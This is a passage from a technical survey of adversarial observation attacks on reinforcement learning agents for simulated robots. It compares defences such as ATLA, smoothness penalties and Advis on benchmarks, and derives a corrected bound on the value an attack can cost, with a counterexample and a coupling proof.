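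Reinforcement learning gives very different agents from one run to the next, so a single lucky run can make a method look good. For each method and robot, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents, ranked them by their lowest score under four older attacks, and picked the median agent. They then trained attackers against that agent alone. This guards against picking the best run, although it doesn't show how much the other 20 would have varied under the learned attack. In each cell below, the first number is the median agent's score without an attack and the second is its lowest score under any of six kinds of attack:

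| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, feedforward | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 7117 / −660 | 5687 / −872 |
| Ordinary, recurrent | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5609 / −886 | 5696 / −513 |
| Penalty only, feedforward | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 3632 / 3028 | 4292 / 2511 |
| ATLA, feedforward | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 5417 / 2170 | 4894 / 33 |
| ATLA, recurrent | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5766 / 2485 | 5612 / 716 |
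| ATLA with penalty, recurrent | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 6157 / 4806 | 5359 / 3765 |

Memory did little for agents that had never trained against an attacker, but combined with ATLA it raised the lowest score on all four robots. On Ant, ATLA without the penalty reached only 716 and the penalty alone 2511, but the two together reached 3765. Zhang and colleagues explain that ATLA mainly corrects weakness in the policy, while the penalty mainly corrects weakness in the neural network. On Hopper, no setting of the penalty alone matched the ATLA agents under attack, and the heaviest penalty they tried cut the unattacked score to 1436.

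Training against a weak attacker can produce worse results than ordinary training. Agents trained with an older gradient attack had lowest scores of 291 on Hopper and 733 on Walker2d, both below those of ordinary agents, though they did better than ordinary agents on HalfCheetah and Ant.

### What stronger attackers found

The policy-space attack sharply lowered the best ATLA scores. The score of the Ant agent trained with ATLA and the penalty fell from 3765 to 220, and that of the corresponding HalfCheetah agent fell from 4806 to 2576. These agents still did far better than ordinary ones, since the same attack lowered an ordinary Ant agent's score to −2580. But most of the ATLA Ant agent's apparent robustness came from the weakness of the earlier attackers. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* then put its own attacker into the alternating loop, and the resulting agents had lowest scores of 2986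 on Ant and 3840 on HalfCheetah.

Andam and colleagues retested ATLA in 2026 with feedforward agents and no penalty. On HalfCheetah, their ATLA agent scored 5401 without an attack and 343 under the strongest one, while an agent trained with only the penalty still scored 3796. On Walker2d, the ATLA agent fell from 6132 to 222. These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2021, because Andam and colleagues tested against many more attackers and trained every agent for 2 million steps. Zhang and colleagues gave ATLA 5 million steps on these robots because learning against an attacker takes longer. The low scores under attack could therefore come from the additional attackers or the shorter training.

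They also found a programming error that may have affected many published results. To compute the smoothness penalty, the program searches near the true state for the observation that changes the agent's actions most. At the true state, the change and its gradient are both zero, so the search needs random noise to get started. The original code multiplied this noise by the step size one time too many. The step size was tiny early in training, so the search hardly moved and the penalty had little effect. Later programs, including the one for ATLA, inherited the error.

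### Training without a separate attacker

ATLA has to collect experience twice, once for the agent and once for the attacker. It also can't easily reuse old data, because the attacker's stored experience describes how an earlier version of the agent responded. Off-policy methods such as SAC are efficient because they reuse old data.

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the attacker from what the agent already knows. By Russo and Proutiere's formula, the attacker's values follow from the victim's action values under continued attack, $Q(s,a)$, which the agent learns for its own training anyway. In one version of the method, the attacker shows $\hat s$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to

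$$p(\hat s|s)\exp\Big(-\frac1\lambda\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,Q(s,a)\Big),$$

where $p$ is uniform over $B(s)$ and $\lambda$ controls how harsh the attack is. (The full formula has another term, which rewards randomness in the agent's actions.) If one observation leaves the agent with a value of 9 and another with 10, the attacker shows the first 2.7 times as often when $\lambda=1$ and about 22,000 times as often when $\lambda=0.1$. The second version uses a gradient search to find the worst observation and mixes it with random ones.

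This reduced training on HalfCheetah to 1 million steps, from 10 million for ATLA with PPO, and on Ant to 3 million, from 20 million. The better version for each robot had a lowest score under attack of 4647 on HalfCheetah and 4981 on Walker2d, compared with 3504 and 2359 for ATLA. But the new attacker does not account for all of the improvement. SAC with only a smoothness penalty did even better on Walker2d, with 5180, and SAC with no defence still scored 2979 under attack on Hopper, more than any agent trained with PPO. On Ant, the best new agent scored 2757, below the 3196 of PPO with a penalty.

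Andam and colleagues train without any attacker, using only the episodes that ordinary PPO training produces. Their method, called Advis, asks how likely each recorded episode would have been under attack and weights its return accordingly. It first computes bounds on what the policy network can output within $B(s)$. From these it derives $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, which gives each recorded action its lowest possible probability if the action was better than average and its highest if it was not. The weight of an episode is

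$$\prod_k\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k|s_k)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data. If an episode contains three good actions and an attack could halve the probability of each, its weight is $1/8$. Training then raises the weighted average return, or shrinks its distance from the ordinary return.

Such products quickly become tiny or enormous over long episodes, so Andam and colleagues apply them to short stretches and raise the perturbation budget gradually. The method can also miss actions that are harmful only because the attack continues afterwards, since it judges actions by how well they turned out without an attack.

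Nevertheless, the agents' lowest scores were the highest of six defensive methods on each robot. These scores were 4111 on HalfCheetah, 1569 on Hopper and 2155 on Walker2d, although the lead on HalfCheetah was only 83 points. On Hopper, this robustness came with a lower score without an attack, 2600 compared with 3555 for an agent trained with the penalty. With similar batch sizes, training took about 1.4 times as long as ordinary PPO, compared with 2.1 times for ATLA and 3.9 times for its policy-space version.

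### When the attacker is too strong for training

A strong attacker is what one wants for a test, but it may be a poor training partner. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared ordinary PPO with training against the strongest attacker they could compute:

| Robot | Ordinary: no attack / lowest | Strongest attacker: no attack / lowest | Loss without an attack |
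|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 32% |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 55% |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 72% |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 68% |

The Ant agent in the last row lost almost nothing when attacked, but mainly because it had so little to lose.

Li and colleagues allow only perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged, so in theory an optimal policy loses nothing under attack and this trade-off need not exist. They attribute the trade-off to the learning process. Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop when no small step helps. A strong attacker sharply lowers the return of every fragile policy, so if all the paths from a mediocre robust policy to a good one lead through fragile ones, learning gets stuck at the mediocre one. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting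 policies got stuck this way.

Their remedy is to weaken the attacker during training. The weaker attacker picks the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most, whether or not this lowers the agent's reward. The attack MDP was meant to replace short-sighted attacks like this one, yet this one trained better agents. Compared with training against the strongest attacker, unattacked scores were 75% to 156% higher, and the lowest scores under attack were 4% higher on Hopper and 61% to 209% higher on the other robots. Because both scores improved, the losses in the table can't simply be the result of trading unattacked performance for robustness. Mixing in ordinary training gave lowest scores under attack of 1340 on Hopper, 2699 on Walker2d, 3181 on HalfCheetah and 2825 on Ant, with unattacked scores close to or above those of ordinary PPO.

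How much unattacked score an agent loses depends on the training method. In the 2021 experiments, feedforward ATLA agents lost between 14% and 30% of their unattacked score. Recurrent ATLA agents scored 1.5% lower than ordinary recurrent agents on Ant and no lower on the other robots.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, worry about a different failure, in which the attack makes the task impossible. If an agent has to cross a narrow bridge and the attacker can hide the bridge's edges, the agent always falls and never finds out what it should have done. In open country the same attack might be harmless. They therefore limit the attack separately in each situation, so that an agent adapted to it could still achieve

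$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{nominal}}-Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

where $Q_{\text{nominal}}$ is the best achievable value without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best achievable value under the strongest one. If these are 100 and 20, then $\alpha=0.6$ means that a value of 68 must remain within reach.

These values are unknown for a real task, so the practical version uses neural networks to estimate them for a slightly older copy of the agent. It finds the greatest attack strength that appears to stay within the limit, then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that value. A gradient attack sets the direction. On HalfCheetah, agents trained with a fixed attack strength did well only near that strength. Drawing the strength at random made agents robust to a wider range of strengths, and the adaptive limit with $\alpha=0.6$ did better still, both without an attack and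 at every strength tested. These results come from three training runs per setting on one robot, and the HalfCheetah task involves no bridge crossing. The tests also used gradient attacks, so a learned attacker might still find weaknesses in these agents.

### Current benchmarks

Andam and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far. They tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 that worked in policy space, 600 that chose perturbations directly and 432 that used robust Sarsa. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and about 200. Each attack ran for 1,000 episodes instead of the usual 20 or 50, which reduced the effect of chance. Testing six agents took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot. Random samples of 7 to 56 robust Sarsa settings never found a stronger attack than the full grid did.

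They also show that averaging over attackers can be misleading. Of five agents tested against the 432 policy-space settings, the one with the best average failed completely under a few of them. They recommend reporting the lowest score together with the average over the strongest few per cent of attackers. The number of attackers included in that average can change the ranking. On Walker2d, Advis did better than the smoothness penalty against the strongest 2% of attackers, but worse when the average covered more of them.

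*RoAd-RL*, a public benchmark by Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), covers more combinations but uses much weaker attacks. It tests agents for a lunar landing game and a motorway driving task in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, over 115,200 episodes. The defences alter the observations before they reach the agent, and some do more harm than the attacks. In the landing game, one agent kept 79% of its normal score under the fast gradient sign method, but its score became negative when a detector replaced suspicious observations with the last one it had accepted. Averaging the last three observations was the most reliable defence in that game, and raised another agent's score under a repeated gradient attack from 59% to 75% of normal.

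All the attacks in *RoAd-RL* are gradient attacks that treat each observation separately, so its scores are weak evidence of worst-case values. The results for the first landing agent show why, since the single-step attack hurt it more than the ten-step version did, although the extra steps are meant to make the agent's preferred action even less likely. On the motorway, an agent trained with PPO kept exactly 100% of its normal score under every attack and every defence, but an agent that had learned to do the same thing whatever it saw would get the same result.

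## How much value a change in action probabilities can cost

A learned attack shows that a victim can do at least this badly, but not that no stronger attack exists. A guarantee has to bound the loss from above, and Zhang and colleagues gave such a bound in 2020. It depends on the victim's policy through a single number, the action shift

$$\delta=\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

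This is the largest total variation distance between the victim's action distribution at a true state and its distribution at an observation the attacker may show there. If $\delta$ is zero, the attacker cannot change the victim's behaviour at all. Theorem 5 of the 2020 paper states that the loss grows at most in proportion to $\delta$:

$$\max_s\Big\{V_\pi(s)-\min_\nu V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\Big\}\le\alpha\,\delta,\qquad \alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max},$$

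where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The constant $\alpha$ depends on the environment and not on the policy.

The theorem has the right form, but its constant is too small. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found the mistake and replaced the constant with $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$.

### The missing factor

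Zhang and colleagues based their proof on a theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) that compares two policies in the same environment. In their proof, the second policy is the one the victim follows under attack, $\pi'(a|s)=\pi(a|\nu(s))$.

The theorem averages over the states that a policy visits, weighted by

$$d(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s).$$

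The factor $1-\gamma$ makes these weights add up to 1, so multiplying an average under $d$ by $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns it back into a discounted sum over time.

In the special case that Zhang and colleagues needed, the theorem gives

$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi'}(s_0)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)\big)r(s,a)\Big]+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[D_{TV}(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi'(\cdot|s))\big],$$

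where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $d$ belongs to the unattacked victim starting from $s_0$. The first term is the change in immediate reward in the states that the unattacked victim visits. The second allows for the attacked victim ending up in other states. The sum over actions is at most $2R_{\max}\delta$, so together the terms are at most

$$2R_{\max}\delta\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)=\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

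Zhang and colleagues leave out the $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front of the first term when they quote the inequality in their appendix. As a result, the bracket in $\alpha$ has a 1 where it should have $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Andam and colleagues call the error minor, and it is numerically small. The old constant equals the corrected one times $1-\gamma+\gamma^2$, which is never below 0.75. With $R_{\max}=1$, the old and corrected constants are 6 and 8 for $\gamma=0.5$, 182 and 200 for $\gamma=0.9$, and 19,802 and 20,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. But a bound with too small a constant is not guaranteed to hold, and other researchers have copied the error. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) restates the theorem with the same bracketed expression, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of the total variation distance. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* uses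 the old constant in a bound that averages over states.

### An exact formula for the loss

There is a shorter way to the corrected bound, which also shows what the loss consists of. Let $\nu$ be the optimal attack, and let $Q_{\pi\circ\nu}(s,a)$ be the victim's action value when the attack continues afterwards. Write both values of a state as averages of action values, then add and subtract $\sum_a\pi(a|s)Q_{\pi\circ\nu}(s,a)$:

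$$V_\pi(s)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)=\underbrace{\sum_a\big[\pi(a|s)-\pi(a|\nu(s))\big]Q_{\pi\circ\nu}(s,a)}_{g(s)}+\sum_a\pi(a|s)\big[Q_\pi(s,a)-Q_{\pi\circ\nu}(s,a)\big].$$

The two action values in the last sum include the same immediate reward, so they differ only in the value of the next state. The last sum is therefore $\gamma$ times the expected loss at the next state, when the victim acts on the truth in $s$. In words, the loss in a state is $g(s)$ plus the discounted loss in the state that follows. Applying this again at the next state, and at the one after that, gives

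$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t g(s_t)\Big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[g(s)\big].$$

This is the performance difference identity, which Achiam and colleagues trace to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) proves the version used here, for episodes of fixed length. Each $g(s)$ is the value the victim loses from one deception in state $s$, given that the attack continues afterwards. The average is over the states the victim would have visited without any attack.

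We can check this on the machine that breaks in overdrive, again with overdrive probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 and $\gamma=0.9$. Under attack the running machine is worth 3.51, so normal operation is worth $1+0.9\times3.51=4.16$ and overdrive is worth 2. One deception therefore lowers the value by $g=0.2\times(4.16-2)=0.432$. Without an attack the machine survives each step with probability 0.9, so the discounted number of steps it runs is $1/(1-0.81)=5.26$. Multiplying this by $g$ gives 2.28, the difference between the values of 5.79 and 3.51 found earlier.

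We can get a general bound on $g(s)$ by turning one action distribution into the other, moving probability between actions. The total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move, and each unit moved changes the average of $Q_{\pi\circ\nu}$ by at most the gap between its highest and lowest values. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves this step by measuring the function from the midpoint of its range, so that no value is more than half the range away.

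All action values lie between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so their range is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Hence $g(s)\le 2R_{\max}\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, and the identity contributes the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$:

$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0)\le\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The argument depends only on the range of the rewards, so if they lie between $m$ and $M$, then $M-m$ can replace $2R_{\max}$. This halves the bound when the lowest reward is zero. Adding 10 to every reward also leaves the new bound unchanged, whereas it increases $R_{\max}$, and so the original bound, without changing the attack or the damage it can do.

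Of the two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$, one counts how often the attacker can deceive the victim, and the other measures how much of the future each mistake can worsen. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) explains the same two factors in a bound for pairs of processes that differ slightly at every step.

### A victim that loses more than the old bound allows

The following example shows that the old constant is itself wrong, in addition to the gap in its proof. The victim starts in a state where the correct action gives a reward of 1 and keeps it there. The wrong action gives a reward of $-1$ and moves it to a second state, where the reward is $-1$ at every step forever, whatever the victim does. When the victim observes the true state, it always takes the correct action. The attacker can show it one false observation, for which the victim takes the wrong action with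 probability $\delta$.

The action shift is $\delta$ and $R_{\max}$ is 1. Let $L$ be the loss in the first state. With probability $\delta$ the victim errs and its value drops from $1/(1-\gamma)$ to $-1/(1-\gamma)$. Otherwise it earns its usual reward and faces the same loss one step later:

$$L=\delta\,\frac{2}{1-\gamma}+(1-\delta)\,\gamma L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=\frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-\delta)\big)}.$$

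For $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, the attack lowers the victim's value from 2 to about 1.9208. This loss of about 0.0792 exceeds the old bound of 0.06 but is within the corrected bound of 0.08.

As $\delta$ shrinks, $L/\delta$ approaches $2/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the corrected constant is the smallest that can hold for all victims in a bound proportional to $\delta$.

This example does not contradict the version with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That version uses the square root of the divergence, and since the square root is about 0.1 here, it allows a loss of up to 0.43. Its proof still has the same gap, but replacing the factor $\sqrt2\,[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ with $\sqrt2/(1-\gamma)^2$ closes it.

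### Running the two trajectories side by side

The most that any victim with action shift $\delta$ can lose is $R_{\max}$ times the loss in this example. The proof uses a coupling, which runs an attacked and an unattacked copy of the victim side by side and arranges the chance events so that both copies follow the same trajectory for as long as possible.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a training method that limits how far a policy may move in one update, uses the same device to compare an old policy with a new one. The device relies on the standard fact that if two distributions have total variation distance $\delta$, we can draw an action from each so that the two actions agree with probability $1-\delta$. For example, the distributions $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.7,0.3)$ share a probability of 0.7 on the first action and 0.1 on the second, which totals 0.8. With probability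 0.8, we draw a single action from this shared part and use it for both distributions. With probability 0.2, the two actions differ, and over both cases each action still follows its own distribution.

The argument then has four steps:

1. Start both copies in the same state. As long as they are together, their action distributions differ by at most $\delta$, so they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\delta$.
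2. If the actions agree, give both copies the same next state and the same reward.
3. All actions from step 0 to step $t$ then agree with probability at least $(1-\delta)^{t+1}$.
4. If the copies have parted, assume the worst, namely that the unattacked one earns $R_{\max}$ and the attacked one $-R_{\max}$ at every step from then on.

Adding up the largest possible difference at each step gives

$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0)\le2R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\big(1-(1-\delta)^{t+1}\big)=\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-\delta)\big)}.$$

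In the example, the copies diverge as often as they can under this argument, and each divergence leads to the worst case, so the loss equals the bound.

The same denominator appears near the end of the 2015 proof, but the last line replaces it with the simpler $(1-\gamma)^2$. Lobel and Parr (2024) keep it in their bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The simulation lemma is a standard bound on the error in a policy's predicted value when the model of the environment is slightly wrong. It applies to an attack because the attack changes each state's transition probabilities and expected reward by a limited amount. Rescaling the rewards turns their bound into the formula above. They also prove that the bound is tight, using a two-state example much like the one here.

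Lobel and Parr explain why the usual proof overestimates the damage. It counts more probability as having diverged at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. Tracking the overlap between the two distributions avoids this, because probability that has already diverged is not counted again. They also interpret the result as a change of discount factor. Discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to a process that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. The attack raises this probability to $1-\gamma(1-\delta)$, so for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$ it cuts the expected length from 100 steps to about 50.

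The coupling bound also settles when the theorem of 2020 is true as stated. The old bound is the larger of the two whenever

$$\delta\ge\frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{1-\gamma+\gamma^2},$$

so it holds for every victim with a shift of that size. For smaller shifts, the example breaks it. The threshold is $1/3$ for $\gamma=0.5$, about 0.011 for $\gamma=0.9$ and about 0.0001 for $\gamma=0.99$.

The argument also holds for attackers with memory. If the victim has memory, that memory may contain false observations from earlier steps, so $\delta$ must measure the shift between the victim's action distribution after a truthful history and its distribution after any falsified version of that history.

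### Shifts too large for the linear bound

An attack can reduce the victim's value by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the difference between receiving $R_{\max}$ at every step and receiving $-R_{\max}$ at every step. The linear bound reaches this limit at $\delta=1-\gamma$, so it is uninformative for any $\delta$ at or above that value. For $\gamma=0.99$, this threshold is a 1% probability of changing the victim's action.

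The coupling bound never exceeds the largest possible loss, and reaches it only at $\delta=1$. The table gives both bounds as a share of that loss:

| Action shift $\delta$ | Linear, $\gamma=0.9$ | Coupling, $\gamma=0.9$ | Linear, $\gamma=0.99$ | Coupling, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 34% | 500% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 53% | 1,000% | 92% |
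| 0.2 | 200% | 71% | 2,000% | 96% |

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* gives a numerical example that matches the entries for $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 10 and the linear bound on the loss is 5, so the paper concludes that a 5% change per step can halve the total value. The coupling argument also applies here and lowers the bound to 3.45, about a third of the total.

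The last two columns show that the better formula does not help much when the discount factor is high. With $\gamma=0.99$, a victim with an action shift of 0.1 might lose almost nothing or 92% of the range, and $\delta$ alone does not determine which. The 92% bound is tight, because the victim in the example loses that much.

Most victims are far from this worst case. For the machine in overdrive, the linear bound with the corrected constant is 80 and the coupling bound is about 29, but the actual loss is 2.28, and the victim could lose at most 5.79. The bounds allow for a single wrong action turning the best possible future into the worst, whereas breaking the machine reduces the victim's value by about 2.

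For a deterministic victim, $\delta$ is either 0 or 1. It is 0 if no allowed observation changes the victim's action in any state, and the theorem then proves that the attacker can't cause any loss. If an allowed observation changes the action in even one state, the total variation distance there is 1, so $\delta$ is 1 and both bounds allow the largest possible loss.

### Averaging over the states the victim visits

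A maximum over all states is a harsh measure, because one fragile state that the victim hardly ever visits can make $\delta$ equal to 1. Andam and colleagues replace it with an average. Writing $D(s)$ for the total variation distance between $\pi(\cdot|s)$ and $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, their bound is

$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0)\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[D(s)\big].$$

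They derive it from Achiam and colleagues' theorem, but it also follows from the identity above if we bound $g(s)$ separately in each state.

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1$, and the attacker can change the victim's action with certainty in one state and not at all elsewhere. If this state accounts for 1% of the discounted visits, the averaged bound is $200\times0.01=2$, while the bounds based on $\delta$ allow a loss of 20.

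The bound averages over the states that the *unattacked* victim visits, but it also covers attacks that lure the victim into a region where it never normally goes and deceive it there. This is because $g(s)$ contains the action values under continued attack, so whatever happens to the victim after it leaves its usual path counts towards the loss from the deception that made it leave.

This makes the average convenient to estimate. A developer can run the victim without an attacker, record the states it passes through, and compute the largest distance any allowed observation can cause at each state. The last step is difficult when the victim is a neural network.

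Unlike the 2020 theorem, which holds for all starting states at once, the averaged bound holds only for one starting state or a fixed distribution of them. The starting state always has a weight of at least $1-\gamma$, so if the attacker can change the victim's action there with certainty, the averaged bound is at least $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and rules out no possible loss of value. In the example with one fragile state, the averaged bound therefore gives no guarantee for a victim that starts in that state, even if the victim would otherwise rarely go there.

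During training there is another complication, because the recorded states come from a slightly older version of the policy, $\pi_k$. Andam and colleagues show that one may still average over those states if one adds

$$\frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_k}\big[D_{TV}(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi_k(\cdot|s))\big],$$

where $d_k$ gives the visits of the older policy. The extra term is small only if the policy has changed very little since the data were collected. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, its coefficient is 40,000.

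### Taking the quality of the actions into account

The bounds so far treat every change of action as if it could be the worst one. Andam and colleagues also give two bounds that use the advantage of an action, $A_\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s)$, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

One of them uses the victim's nominal advantages, which are calculated without an attack:

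$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0)\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a|\nu(s))A_\pi(s,a)\Big]+\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[D(s)\big],$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The advantage term adds up what each deception would cost if the victim went back to acting on the truth straight afterwards. It is easy to estimate, because both the states and the advantages come from the unattacked victim. For the same reason it can be badly wrong on its own. When an attacker lures the victim into the state $W$ and keeps deceiving it there, as in the earlier example, this term is 1 and the true loss is 19. The distance term makes up for such errors.

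This bound is much better than the plain averaged one when no action is much worse than another. But an advantage can be as large as $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in magnitude, which makes the distance term very large and can make the bound worse. In the counterexample to the old bound, with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, the wrong action has an advantage of $-4$. The advantage term is 0.08 and the distance term is 0.16, so this bound is 0.24, while the plain averaged bound is 0.08.

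Much of this is avoidable. Where Andam and colleagues use the largest advantage of any single action, Achiam and colleagues use the largest *average* advantage of the second policy, here the attacked one:

$$\max_s\Big|\sum_a\pi(a|\nu(s))A_\pi(s,a)\Big|.$$

In the example this is only $0.01\times4=0.04$, because the victim seldom takes the wrong action. The distance term falls to 0.0016 and the whole bound to 0.0816, close to the true loss of 0.0792. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* uses a coupling argument to explain why this term can be so small. The advantage term already accounts for the first time the two policies disagree. An error arises only if they disagree at least twice, which for small shifts has probability proportional to $\delta^2$.

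The other bound uses advantages under continued attack, $A_{\pi\circ\nu}(s,a)=Q_{\pi\circ\nu}(s,a)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$:

$$V_\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0)\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a|s)A_{\pi\circ\nu}(s,a)\Big]+\frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[D(s)\big].$$

This inequality is equivalent to the plain averaged bound. Let $L$ be the loss and $U$ the plain averaged bound. By the performance difference identity, the advantage term equals $-L$, so the inequality is $L\le-L+2U$, which simplifies to $L\le U$. Andam and colleagues use this step when they extend the bound to data from an older policy.

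The paper uses the two advantage bounds to explain why two existing defences, Radial and WocaR-RL, work better when training also penalises the action shift. The explanation is reasonable for Radial, whose training objective matches the nominal advantage term, but weak for WocaR-RL, which favours actions that remain good under attack. The corresponding term equals minus the loss, so reducing it for a given policy increases the loss. WocaR-RL uses the worst-case advantages of the previous policy, so its training aims to raise the worst-case value itself rather than narrow the gap to the nominal value. That may well be a sensible aim, but the inequality doesn't justify it.

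### Large shifts that cost nothing

A small action shift guarantees a small loss, but a large shift can also cause little or no loss. Suppose a robot has to get around a pillar, and the left and right routes are equally long. The robot always goes left at the true observation and always goes right at a false one. The action shift is 1, the largest possible, but the robot loses no value because the two actions have the same value, which makes $g(s)$ zero in the identity.

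The bound of Achiam and colleagues accounts for this. If the attack only switches between equally good actions, the average advantage of the attacked policy is zero in every state, so both terms of the bound are zero. The version by Andam and colleagues doesn't account for this because it uses the largest advantage over all actions, including walking into the pillar, even if no allowed observation makes the agent do that.

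Switching between actions loses no value only if they are equally good in every state where the attacker makes the switch. Once the robot has taken a step to the left, continuing left is shorter. An attacker who then makes it turn right makes it waste a step, and an attacker who can do this repeatedly may keep it in front of the pillar forever.

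## Measuring and limiting the action shift of a trained policy

Every bound on lost value contains the total variation distance between two action distributions, one at the true state and one at a false observation. If the policy is a table of probabilities, this distance is a short sum. It is harder to find for a trained policy, because the actions may be continuous and a neural network computes them. A developer has to find the distance for one false observation, and then the largest such distance over all of $B(s)$.

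### Gaussian policies

A robot controller trained with PPO usually draws its actions from a normal distribution. The network computes the mean $\mu(s)$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the spread, is the same in every state. Zhang and colleagues avoid computing the total variation distance directly and bound it through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, using Pinsker's inequality:

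$$D_{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}}.$$

For two normal distributions with the same covariance, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}=\tfrac12\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)=\tfrac12 m^2,$$

where $m$ is the distance between the two mean actions, measured in standard deviations. Pinsker's inequality then gives $D_{TV}\le m/2$, so limiting the action shift comes down to limiting how far a false observation can move the mean.

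### Deterministic policies with added noise

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a network that outputs one exact action, such as a torque of 0.30. If a false observation changes the torque to 0.31, the two action distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the same as if the torque had reversed. Zhang and colleagues therefore add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each component of the action, so that similar actions give overlapping distributions.

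For actions a small distance $d$ apart, Theorem 6 of their 2020 paper gives a total variation distance of about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,d/\sigma$. This is twice the correct value. The two bell curves have equal height on the plane halfway between their centres. Each distribution puts probability $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$ on its own side of that plane, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the rest on the other side. The event whose probability differs most between the two is landing on one side of the plane, which gives

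$$D_{TV}=\Phi\Big(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\Big)-\Big(1-\Phi\Big(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\Big)\Big)=2\Phi\Big(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\approx\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

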